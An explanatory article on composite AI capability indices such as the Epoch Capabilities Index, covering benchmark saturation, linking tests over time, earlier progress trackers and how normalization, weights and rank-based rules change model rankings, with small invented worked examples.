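# Composite AI capability indices and the linking of benchmarks over time

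## Why combine benchmarks into one scale?

A composite capability index combines an AI model's scores on several benchmarks into a single number. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Each benchmark covers a narrow part of what AI models can do, such as school mathematics, software repair or playing computer games. Most stay useful for only a few years, because models improve until all the leading ones score close to the maximum. Index builders want a measure that is broader than any one benchmark and that continues after individual benchmarks stop being useful. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark results. The ECI draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Claude Fable 5.2 set the ECI record of 174 in November 2026, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report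 in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a score of 150.

Forecasters use such indices to extend trends in AI capabilities. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) extended the trend for leading models to October 2028. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) examines whether a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, broke the trend. Anthropic, which developed that model, introduced its own version of the ECI in the model's system card (2026) to check whether its progress was speeding up. In September 2026 it cited the index again, as one input among several, when it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Epoch AI proposes using the index to detect a sudden acceleration, which would give governments and others more time to respond. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues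 (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, list the provisions of the EU AI Act that already rely on benchmarks themselves, including the rules for deciding which general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

### What a score is

Under the definition that Eriksson and colleagues adopt, a benchmark consists of a test dataset, which pairs each input with the desired output, and a metric, which turns a model's successes and failures into a result, usually a single number. The simplest metric is the share of questions the model answers correctly, so a score of 0.54 means 54% correct. Other benchmarks report the average progress through a game or the mean mark on a grading scheme, which also fall between 0 and 1. Some popular leaderboards instead rank models by a rating with no upper limit, like a chess player's Elo rating, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives this as the reason for leaving them out of the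 ECI.

Low scores have to be compared with the benchmark's chance level, which is the score a model would get by guessing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the chance level is 0.25, so a model that scores 0.30 has shown very little, while 0.30 on a test that requires written answers may be a real achievement. High scores can mislead too, because even a perfect model scores below 1 if the answer key contains errors.

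A model's score also depends on the setting it runs in, and a figure quoted as "the model's score" usually comes from only one setting. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answers 22% of the questions on a mock math competition in its plain mode and 58% when it can think at length first. Epoch AI therefore lists the two settings as separate entries.

### How benchmarks wear out

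A benchmark is informative only while models score somewhere in the middle, and models now pass through the middle quickly. Two models that both score 0 may differ greatly in ability, and a good model and an excellent one may both score close to 1. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first GPT and its successor GPT-2 would both get 0 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, although GPT-2 was far more capable. Similarly, o1 and o3, two much later OpenAI models, would both score close to 1 on WinoGrande, a test of common sense from 2019.

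A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI says benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years, and Ho and colleagues write that some do so in only months.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks for language models and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. It measured saturation using the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on each benchmark's public leaderboard. Dividing this gap by its standard error, the size of gap that chance alone might produce on a test of that length, gives a ratio R. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which equals 1 when the first and fifth models are tied and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Saturation counts as "high" from 0.7 upwards, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. The share of benchmarks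 with high or very high saturation was 43% among those less than two years old and 55% among those older than five years, a difference in the expected direction but too small to be statistically significant.

The figure of 29 saturated benchmarks, about half the total, depends on how the index is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues computed the standard error from the square root of the number of questions in a test, so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate. A test of 10,000 questions thus counts as one of 100, which widens the margin of error and makes ties more likely. When they used the full number instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five. But the ranking from least to most saturated hardly changed, so it is good evidence about which benchmarks still separate the leading models. The formula also treats the best score so far as the ceiling. Five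 models clustered at 0.20 would therefore raise the index as much as five clustered near 0.99, even though a breakthrough could make the benchmark useful again in the first case.

Keeping the test questions secret made no visible difference to saturation in this sample, but only four of the benchmarks were private, so the comparison is weak. Larger tests did better, as expected, because more questions allow an evaluator to detect smaller differences between models. If a benchmark is a sound test of some skill, saturation may simply mean that models have mastered the skill. It is still a problem for index builders, because a benchmark that every model passes adds almost nothing to a comparison of the newest models.

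Even a large collection of benchmarks can include too few that are hard enough for the most capable models. Anthropic's version of the ECI uses hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, but Anthropic reported in the Mythos Preview system card that most of them were too easy for that model. Because few were near the model's level, the uncertainty around its index value was large.

### Models with no test in common

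Two models often have no benchmark in common, so their scores can't be compared directly. The gaps are visible in a score matrix, a table with a row for each model, a column for each benchmark, and many empty cells. Here is a small part of one, from the data that Epoch AI published with its explanation of the ECI. GSM8K consists of word problems for schoolchildren, OTIS Mock AIME imitates an American competition for strong high-school students, and the FrontierMath problems are far harder than either.

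| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B (February 2023) | 0.54 | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.92 | 0.01 | – |
| GPT-5, high setting (August 2025) | – | 0.91 | 0.27 |

LLaMA-65B, a model from Meta, shares no column with GPT-5. GPT-4 connects them, since it did better than LLaMA-65B on GSM8K and much worse than GPT-5 on the mock competition. That is enough to put the three in order, if one accepts that a model which is better at one kind of mathematics is better at the others. It is not enough to say how large each step was. The same data show how thin such a bridge can be. Only five entries have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, two of them versions of GPT-4, and all five score at least 0.82 on the easier test and at most 0.07 on the harder one. They had nearly finished with one benchmark and barely started on the other. No entry has scores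 on both GSM8K and FrontierMath. (The full index is in a better position, because 36 further benchmarks supply other routes between old models and new.)

Most pairings of a model and a benchmark have no score. Epoch AI's data held 1,123 scores for 147 models and 39 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 5,733 in a complete table. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, also about a fifth, even after they dropped every model with three scores or fewer.

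Most of the gaps have ordinary causes. A developer cannot report a score on a benchmark that does not yet exist, and running an old model on a new test takes time and money, as when Epoch AI ran GPT-4 on the mock competition. A developer also learns little from giving its newest model a test that the previous generation got almost entirely right. Evaluators also prioritize some models over others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the institute tests leading models first, so its coverage of smaller ones is patchier.

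### Combining and linking

Combining benchmarks and linking them are separate tasks that are easy to confuse. Combining means forming one number from different benchmarks at a single date. If an evaluator runs all of this autumn's models on the same ten up-to-date benchmarks, no scores are missing, and the index builder only has to decide how much each benchmark should count. Linking, which the AI literature often calls "stitching", means placing results from different tests on one scale, so that a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 can have comparable scores even though they were run on different tests. It requires some models that were run on both the old and new tests, and an assumption about how a score on one translates into a score on the other.

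Combining benchmarks across subjects and linking them over time can each be done without the other. The three mathematics benchmarks above could be linked into a long series that measures only mathematics, and an index of coding, law and medicine could work well for a single period with no link to the past. The two tasks also raise different disputes. Whether coding should count double, for example, is a question about combining, and the answer has no bearing on how much harder FrontierMath is than GSM8K.

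There are two main ways to build a composite index. The first is a fixed-weight average, in which the builder chooses a weight for each benchmark, converts the scores to a common scale and averages them. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, builds indices for particular professions this way. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the company runs every component benchmark itself and weights each capability by how often it comes up in real work in the field. Readers can check the arithmetic and change weights they disagree with. The method works best when every model has a score on every benchmark. When models are missing different scores, averaging can produce misleading results.

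In a latent-variable model, the builder assumes that each AI model has an unobserved number, its latent capability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty on the same scale. A computer then searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce the scores. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where both players and puzzles can have ratings. The ECI uses this method because it can, in principle, handle missing scores as long as the benchmarks have enough models in common. The method depends on the strong assumption that a single number can fully describe what a model can do. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, since one model may be better at code and another at images. They keep the assumption because it is simple and the results fit the scores tolerably well.

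Such a model also needs a link function, the assumed curve that relates capability to score. Capability may keep rising but a score cannot exceed 1, so a straight line does not work. The usual choice is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is shaped like a stretched S, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Here x is the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, scaled by how steep the curve is on that benchmark. At x = 1 the expected score is 0.73.

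The logit reverses this calculation. It converts a score p between 0 and 1 into ln(p/(1 − p)), which can be any real number. For example, the logit of 0.73 is about 1.

### Four invented models

A matrix with thousands of cells is too large to check by hand, so this example uses one with twelve. Suppose developers release four models, A, B, C and D, in that order, and there are three benchmarks, Easy, Middle and Hard. All the numbers below are invented. A model's true score on a benchmark is what it would get if luck played no part. Brackets mark the true scores that nobody has measured.

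| Model | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.12 | (0.02) |
| B | 0.82 | 0.38 | (0.08) |
| C | (0.95) | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| D | (0.99) | (0.92) | 0.62 |

Evaluators have run Easy on A and B, Middle on A, B and C, and Hard on C and D. An index builder therefore has seven scores, and A and D have no benchmark in common. With real models, the five bracketed scores would be unknown. Here they are available, so readers can apply a method to the seven visible scores and compare its answer with the full table.

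## How was AI progress tracked before capability indices?

Researchers compared old and new AI systems decades before anyone built a capability index. Chess programs have one of the longest records, and they could be compared even when, like models A and D, they had never taken the same test.

### Chess ratings

A chess program needs no test questions, because it can play other programs. Rating lists turn the results into Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players predicts the result of a game between them. A player who is 50 points ahead should score about 57%, and one who is 200 points ahead about 76%. Two programs can have comparable ratings without ever meeting, as long as a chain of common opponents connects them. Old programs also remain available as opponents, so the test does not wear out as a fixed set of questions does. (Some chatbot leaderboards later adopted the same method,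 with human votes in place of games.)

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, compared several of these lists. On the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) list, the best program gained about 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007. The top rating then jumped, for two possible reasons. In 2008 the SSDF moved some programs to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and the average rating rose by 120 points. A much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, also took the lead at about the same time. Grace separated the two effects using two other lists, CCRL and CEGT, which had not changed their hardware. The top ratings on both also jumped, but by roughly 120 points less than on the SSDF list.

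The CEGT list also had a break at the start of 2012, when all its top programs lost around 200 points at once, although the previous year's software was still available. Grace took this as a sign that the list's keepers had adjusted their method. A chain of games therefore keeps a scale consistent when opponents change, but not when equipment or calculation methods change, and a chess rating measures only chess ability.

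### Six fields with different units

Grace's report covers programs for logic puzzles, chess and other board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, planning problems and machine learning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published it as part of its work on how quickly AI might one day improve itself. Its main finding is that better algorithms contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much progress as better hardware, mostly in small steps that form a fairly smooth curve.

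The largest dataset came from competitions in Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. Three competitions between 2007 and 2011 produced 190,074 solving times on 3,015 problems. The organizers changed most of the problems each time, so Grace had to link results across different problem sets, though on a small scale. Of 1,294 problems that came from industry or were written by hand, 279 appeared in more than one competition. Grace used the 189 that appeared in two consecutive competitions and that at least one program had solved. On average, the best time on these problems fell by 35% over two years, or 19% a year. The organizers also generated new random problems for each competition by the same recipes. For these, Grace compared the 25th and 75th percentiles of the best solving times for each recipe, rather than times on individual problems.

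Even when the same problems were repeated, the average depended on how they were weighted. Solving times ranged over about six orders of magnitude, so a simple total would have mostly reflected the slowest problems. Grace gave every problem equal weight by scaling its times so that the earlier one equaled 1. Grace acknowledges that this understates progress, because a problem that a program happened to solve unusually fast the first time has too much influence on the average.

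Nothing comparable connected one field to another. Progress was measured as a percentage of solving time in SAT and in Elo points in chess. Go programs gained about one handicap stone a year, and the record for factoring grew by 5.5 digits a year. Grace warned that progress that is slowing on one measure is always accelerating on some other. For example, the report found "steeply diminishing progress" in machine learning when measured by percentage accuracy, but noted that one more point of accuracy in machine translation is arguably worth much more at 90% than at 30%. AI Impacts, a research project that summarizes the report on its wiki, cautions that the findings stop in 2013 and that machine learning sped up afterwards.

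### Collections of separate charts

In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organization, wanted to know which kinds of AI would soon raise legal, political and safety questions. It found no good single place to look up the best results, so it set out to collect them from the whole field. In *Measuring the Progress of AI Research (Archived)*, Eckersley and Nasser (2017) merged Grace's data, the SSDF ratings and several other collections into a public notebook. They organized the data into problems (such as recognizing images), metrics (usually a score on one dataset) and measurements (the score of one system on one date).

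Eckersley and Nasser's notebook had a separate table and chart for each metric. In the tables, the best accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, rises from 80.0% in July 2011 to 96.5% in February 2015. The error rate on ImageNet, a larger image-recognition contest, falls from 28% in 2010 to 2.3% in 2017. When a new version of a dataset appeared, Eckersley and Nasser added a second line to the same graph. They plotted two versions of a test in which programs answer questions about photographs this way, with no conversion between them.

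The notebook contains one proposal for linking tests over time. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, had begun to give its entrants a standard test, but the questions changed every year, so Eckersley and Nasser called the metric unstable. They suggested that the organizers also give each year's questions to the most successful entrants from earlier years. Those chatbots would then have had scores on both the old and new tests.

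Stanford's AI Index began in the same year. Yoav Shoham, the computer scientist who conceived it, complained in Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* that people were discussing AI without the data to judge its progress. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) has three groups of measures. The first covers activity, such as conference attendance and investment, the second covers technical performance, such as how well computers understand images or prove theorems, and the third relates the trends to one another. Despite its name, the AI Index did not give each AI system a single capability score.

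### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Language researchers adopted a single score. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine tasks that test English understanding, including judging grammar, detecting the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The GLUE score is the plain average of the nine results. If a task has two metrics, GLUE averages those first. Systems had to produce results on all nine tasks, so no scores were missing.

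GLUE averages scores from tasks measured on different scales, counting a point on each as equal. Uninformed guessing scores 0 on the grammar task, which is measured by a correlation, but about 50% on a balanced task with two possible answers. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how researchers nevertheless came to use GLUE as a general marker of progress in their field.

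GLUE remained a useful test for little more than a year. An early system built on a model called ELMo scored 66.5, OpenAI's first GPT scored 72.8, and Google's BERT scored 80.2. By July 2019 the best system had reached 88.4, above the 87.1 estimated for people without special expertise. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with *SuperGLUE*, a set of eight harder tasks. They tested BERT on candidate tasks and dropped those it solved too easily, along with those that people could not do without extensive training. They weighted the eight tasks equally because they had no fair criterion for weighting them differently.

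The new average started a new scale. BERT and the human estimate are the two reference points that the SuperGLUE paper gives for both benchmarks:

| | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.2 | 69.0 |
| Human estimate | 87.1 | 89.8 |

BERT scores 11.2 points lower on SuperGLUE than on GLUE, while the human estimate is 2.7 points higher, so adding or subtracting a constant cannot convert one benchmark's scores to the other's. A straight line through the BERT and human scores also fails, because it would give the ELMo system about 28 on SuperGLUE, where a program that always picks the most frequent answer gets 47.1.

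Wang and colleagues kept GLUE's two hardest tasks in SuperGLUE, which might have been used to link scores on the two benchmarks. But they changed the format of one, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. Only the other, a test of whether one text follows from another, kept the same data and format. A single task would be a weak basis for linking two averages, and they did not try to use it that way.

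### Charts with the human level at zero

Since people had taken most of these tests, the human score looked like a natural common reference point. The SuperGLUE paper already included a chart of GLUE results with human performance set to 1. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, drew a chart of several popular benchmarks, with the first result on each at −1 and human performance at 0. If s is a system's score, f the first score on the benchmark and h the human score, the rescaled value is

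z = (s − f)/(h − f) − 1 = (s − h)/(h − f).

On a benchmark where the first system scored 0.40 and people score 0.90, a system with 0.65 has covered half the distance and gets −0.5. A system with 0.95 gets +0.1. The formula also works for error rates, where lower is better, because the signs cancel.

In the chart, the lines for older benchmarks take many years to climb to zero, and those for newer ones take only a few. It is tempting to read these lines as one long climb, with each benchmark taking over when the last one reaches the human level. The four invented models from the previous section show what goes wrong. Suppose that people score 0.90 on all three benchmarks. The seven visible scores then become:

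| Model | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | – |
| B | −0.20 | −0.67 | – |
| C | – | −0.22 | −1 |
| D | – | – | −0.44 |

Model C is close to the human level on Middle and at the bottom on Hard. D's only value is lower than B's value on Easy, even though D is far more capable and would score 0.99 on Easy. The formula starts every benchmark at −1, however good the first system was. It also counts the distance from −1 to 0 as one unit on every benchmark, although that distance covers 0.40 of the raw scale on Easy and 0.78 on Middle.

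The zero points also differ between benchmarks, because each is set by the people who took that test, under that test's conditions. The human baseline for GLUE came from non-experts, who averaged 87.1, while the human estimate on two of the SuperGLUE tasks was a perfect score. If systems cross zero on one benchmark in 2019 and on another in 2021, the chart shows the two dates but not how much more capable systems became in between.

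A high benchmark score may not carry over to a closely related test. Kiela and colleagues report that systems scoring above 90% on two standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another could not exceed 50% on later rounds of Adversarial NLI. That benchmark uses the same task, with three possible answers, but people wrote its questions to fool a current model.

Dynabench, the platform that the paper introduced, extended this approach to other tasks. In each round, people write questions that defeat one of the best current systems, and other people check that the answers are correct. New questions keep the test from wearing out. But each round can target a different system, so a score of 50% in one round need not represent the same ability as 50% in the next. The platform was also a poor source for human-relative charts. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*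 (2023) found that most Dynabench tasks did not report human performance at all. (METR, an organization that tests AI models, later made a different comparison with people, based on how long tasks take them.)

### A map of 3,765 benchmarks

The AI Index followed a few selected benchmarks for each type of task. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) tried to cover all of computer vision and language processing. They took results for 3,765 benchmarks and 947 tasks from Papers With Code, a public repository. Their main finding was that a large share of benchmarks quickly approached saturation, while many others were never widely used. Only 51% had results from three or more points in time.

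To compare records in different units, Ott and colleagues calculated each new record's relative improvement:

r = (new record − previous record)/(last record − first record).

The improvements on any benchmark always add up to 1, so they show when progress happened but not how much there was. A benchmark whose record goes from 40 to 60 to 80 has two improvements of 0.5, and so does one whose record goes from 90 to 91 to 92. Ott and colleagues would have preferred a proper floor and ceiling for each benchmark, but nobody had established them for most benchmarks. They describe their work as a study of benchmarking practice more than of gains in capability.

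Ott and colleagues also grouped 1,079 record curves by shape, drawing on 654 benchmarks with enough results. Of these curves, 460 most resembled steady growth, 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed flat before a sudden rise. A flat curve does not prove saturation, since researchers may have lost interest or failed to find a better method. From a sample of 365 papers, they estimated that the repository held only about a third of all record results. That estimate is rough, because only 14 papers in the sample reported a record that counted towards it.

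### What was missing

None of the projects that tracked several benchmarks had a rule for converting a score on one, such as GLUE, into the score on another, such as SuperGLUE, that reflects the same capability. Elo ratings have a rule of this kind, because the formula predicts the result between any two players, but it applies only within a single game. Some of the data needed to link benchmarks already existed. BERT had scores on both GLUE and SuperGLUE, and Grace noted that the organizers of an image-recognition contest sometimes ran new programs on datasets from earlier years. But nobody had combined such overlaps with an assumption about how scores on different benchmarks relate.

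Among the surveys of AI as a whole, the AI Index is still published annually. EFF has not updated its notebook since 2017 but keeps it online as an archive. Grace's report was a one-time publication, and the results that Ott and colleagues analyzed end in mid-2021.

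## How do normalization and weights change an average?

To average benchmark scores, an index builder must choose how to put them on a common scale (normalization) and how much each benchmark counts (its weight). Either choice can change which model comes first. For example, two invented models, P and Q, take two tests. On a four-option multiple-choice test, P scores 0.70 and Q scores 0.60. On an open-answer test, P scores 0.20 and Q scores 0.31.

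### The raw mean and chance correction

The raw mean, which GLUE and SuperGLUE used, is the plain average of a model's scores on n benchmarks:

mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n.

P gets 0.450 and Q gets 0.455, so Q is slightly ahead. Readers can check this result easily, and it doesn't change when other models are added. But counting every point equally fails badly when the scales differ. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Atari video games, where researchers divide a program's score by a human's. On a few games, such as Atlantis, programs score orders of magnitude more than people, and those games dominate the mean. Researchers have therefore begun to report the median instead, which can rank the programs differently.

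Chance correction removes the advantage of guessing. If c is the chance level, the corrected score is

(s − c)/(1 − c),

which is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect result. The formula follows from a simple picture of test-taking. A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random has an expected score of k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives the corrected score. Real models don't fit this picture exactly, since they may rule out two options and guess between the others. They can also score below chance, which makes the corrected score negative.

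On the four-option test, P's score becomes 0.60 and Q's becomes 0.467. The open-answer scores do not change, because guessing gains nothing there. The means are now 0.400 for P and 0.388 for Q, so P is ahead. The order reverses because dividing by 0.75 widens P's lead on the multiple-choice test from 0.10 to 0.133, which exceeds Q's lead of 0.11 on the other test. Subtracting c lowers both models' scores by the same amount, so it does not affect their order. Chance correction therefore changes the weights. A raw point on a four-option test now counts a third more than a point on an open-answer test, and a point on a two-option test counts double.

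Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models that drew over 2 million visitors in ten months (InfoQ, 2024), added up raw scores in its first version. The second version subtracts the score expected from random guessing on each benchmark and stretches the remaining range to run from 0 to 100 before averaging, as Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* describes. The launch post, *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, presents the new average as fairer.

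A benchmark can contain parts with different chance levels, so the leaderboard sets the chance level separately for each part, as a maintainer explained in the Hugging Face thread *Raw results to normalized results*. The murder mysteries in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, have two possible answers, so the chance level is 0.50 and a raw score of 0.60 normalizes to 0.20. Researchers still use the formula. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), for example, applies it when comparing models trained on different collections of Arabic, Hindi and Turkish text.

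### Scaling by the other models' scores

Some metrics have no natural maximum, so an index builder may take the scale from the models themselves. Min-max scaling uses the lowest and highest scores on each benchmark:

(s − min)/(max − min).

Min-max normalization gives the best model on each test a 1 and the worst a 0. If P and Q are the only models, each gets one 1 and one 0, and they tie. Adding a third model, R, that is worse than both on both tests can break the tie in either direction. If R scores 0.30 on the multiple-choice test and 0.10 on the other, the means are 0.738 for P and 0.875 for Q. If R instead scores 0.55 and 0, they are 0.823 for P and 0.667 for Q. The order of P and Q therefore depends on R's scores, even when their own scores stay the same.

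A z-score measures how far a model is from the average, in units of the typical spread:

z = (s − μ)/σ,

where μ is the mean score on the benchmark and σ the standard deviation. The purpose is to stop benchmarks with widely spread scores from dominating. But three models that score 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96 on a saturated benchmark get the same z-scores as three that score 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80 on a useful one, although luck could easily explain the first set of gaps. A long series has a further problem. If the builder recalculates μ and σ whenever stronger models arrive, the values of old models fall although their answers have not changed. The builder can prevent this by fixing a reference group of models, but the choice of group then affects how much each benchmark counts.

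The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the nth root:

(s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n).

Applied to the chance-corrected scores, it gives P 0.346 and Q 0.380, so Q is ahead again. The three results are:

| Rule | P | Q | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean | 0.450 | 0.455 | Q |
| Mean after chance correction | 0.400 | 0.388 | P |
| Geometric mean after chance correction | 0.346 | 0.380 | Q |

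The geometric mean responds to ratios, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.20 helps as much as one from 0.40 to 0.80. It favors balanced models like Q, and the United Nations uses it in the Human Development Index for a similar reason. Dehghani and colleagues suggest it because an arithmetic mean gives more influence to benchmarks where models have more room to improve. But it works poorly with scores near zero. On a test of 100 questions, improving from one correct answer to two doubles a model's score and raises its geometric mean over two benchmarks by 41%. A single zero makes the whole result zero, and a negative corrected score can leave it undefined.

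### Equal weights are still a choice

Builders of composite indices often give every benchmark the same weight because they have no better way to choose weights, as the SuperGLUE team did. Some propose basing the weights on wages instead. But a benchmark's influence on a ranking, called its effective weight, depends on both its assigned weight and how much its scores vary.

One way to measure the effective weight is to ask what share of the variance in the index comes from each benchmark. If w is the official weight, s the score and I the index, the share is

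w × Cov(s, I)/Var(I),

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far the two vary together. The shares add up to 1. Suppose that two benchmarks have equal weights and their scores are unrelated, with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.05. The first then accounts for 94% of the variance. As a benchmark saturates, its standard deviation among the newest models shrinks, so it gradually loses influence without anyone changing a weight.

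Z-scores give all benchmarks the same spread, but they do not correct for overlap between benchmarks. If an index averages the z-scores of three perfectly correlated coding benchmarks and one unrelated mathematics benchmark with equal weights, coding has 75% of the official weight but accounts for 90% of the variance in the average, because the three coding scores move together. Overlap can also be accidental. Dehghani and colleagues point out that two of the 19 tasks in VTAB, a collection of image tests, use the same pictures, which gives that kind of picture extra weight.

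A common remedy is to average within each skill first and then across skills. In the coding example, this gives each skill half the variance if the two skill averages have the same spread. But the builder now has to decide what counts as one skill, and the result is not better for every purpose. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) compares the two kinds of average for models at an early stage of training. The average by category won 98% of comparisons on how clearly scores stood out from chance, but only 29% on how steadily they rose during training. (Latent-variable models also give benchmarks unequal influence, though the builder does not set those weights by hand.)

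### Counting wins instead of points

Rank-based rules avoid the problem of different scales by using only the order of the models on each benchmark. HELM, a Stanford project that began by testing 30 language models on 42 sets of tasks, according to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), used the mean win rate for its leaderboard. For each benchmark, this rule takes the share of other models that a model beats, and then averages the shares. With m models and n benchmarks,

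mean win rate = (number of wins)/(n × (m − 1)).

Doubling all the scores on one benchmark changes nothing. But a model's win rate depends on its opponents. Suppose X beats Y on two of three benchmarks, so that X has a win rate of 0.67 and Y has 0.33. Then developers release two more models, V and W:

| Benchmark | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | V | W |
| 2 | X | Y | V | W |
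| 3 | Y | V | W | X |

X now has six wins out of nine, which is still 0.67. Y has seven, or 0.78, and takes first place. The benchmark scores of X and Y haven't changed, and neither newcomer is better than Y at anything. The newcomers help Y because they score between Y and X on the third benchmark, which makes Y's single win over X count for more.

The Borda count gives a model one point for every model below it on a benchmark and adds up the points across benchmarks. X gets 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 and Y gets 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. When no scores tie, a model's total equals its number of wins, so the Borda count and the mean win rate produce the same ranking.

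The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that disagrees least with the benchmarks. For each candidate ranking, it counts the pairs of models that a benchmark puts in the opposite order, and adds these counts over all benchmarks. The order X, Y, V, W has three disagreements, all on benchmark 3. Moving Y above X gives four, so Kemeny keeps X in first place. A model that beats every other model on a majority of benchmarks always comes first under this rule. The rule is hard to compute because the number of possible rankings grows rapidly as models are added. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) recommends the Kemeny rule in principle but uses Borda as an approximation. The two rules can pick different winners, as they do in this example.

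All three rules discard the size of the gaps between scores. A model that wins by 0.01 gets the same credit as one that wins by 0.50, so ranks can show which model is ahead but not how fast AI is improving. An old model's win rate also falls as better models appear, for the same reason its z-scores do.

### Arrow's theorem

The trouble with X and Y is an instance of a general result in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision. If benchmarks are voters and models are candidates, a composite ranking is an election. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three candidates, no rule that uses only the voters' rankings can meet all of these conditions:

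- It produces a consistent ranking for every possible combination of votes.
- If every voter prefers one candidate to another, so does the final ranking.
- No single voter always decides the outcome.
- The order of two candidates depends only on how the voters order those two.

The example with V and W violates the fourth condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies the theorem to AI leaderboards and notes that the mean win rate meets the second and third conditions but fails the fourth.

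The theorem does not apply to raw means because they use the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. But using raw means requires assuming that a point on one benchmark is comparable to a point on another, an issue Zhang and Hardt liken to the old dispute over comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. Min-max scaling also uses the size of the gaps, but it brings back the dependence on other models, as the example with R showed.

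Comparing each pair of models by majority vote satisfies the fourth condition, but the results can form a cycle. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for such cycles in HELM's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects. They used metrics rather than benchmarks as voters. On formal logic, with votes from accuracy, speed and brevity, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. They found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. When they averaged ranks instead, adding one model could reverse the order of two others in 44 subjects. On high-school world history, adding a Llama-2 model with the lowest accuracy dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

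These counts come from a search for problem cases. Across all the combinations of models and metrics that Gordienko and colleagues tested, majority voting gave a consistent ranking about 94% of the time. Voting over three accuracy metrics always gave a consistent ranking, but the rate fell to 81% with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. Arrow's theorem covers every possible set of votes, but majority voting usually gives a consistent ranking when the voters, here the metrics, mostly agree. The accuracy metrics were close variants that differed in how strictly they matched a model's answer to the correct one, so benchmarks in different subjects would probably agree less.

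### How much real rankings move

Dehghani and colleagues measured how much a ranking depends on the choice of tests. They recalculated the mean scores of more than 55 models for every subset of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different versions of the top three. Many of the models were variants of the same basic design, so small differences between them may explain part of these changes. VTAB was more varied, with 32 models and three categories of images, and each category had a different winner.

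Zhang and Hardt kept the same tests and measured how easily someone could disturb the ranking. In seven collections that rank models by average score, they replaced some of the correct answers on a test with random ones. This preserves the expected order of the models on that test but shrinks the gaps between them, so it has the same effect as lowering the test's weight. They then searched by computer for the combination of changes that would disturb the final ranking most. On the first Open LLM Leaderboard, changes that left every test with at least half its weight could reverse the order of 13% of all pairs among the top 100 models, and move one model by 45% of the greatest possible distance in the ranking.

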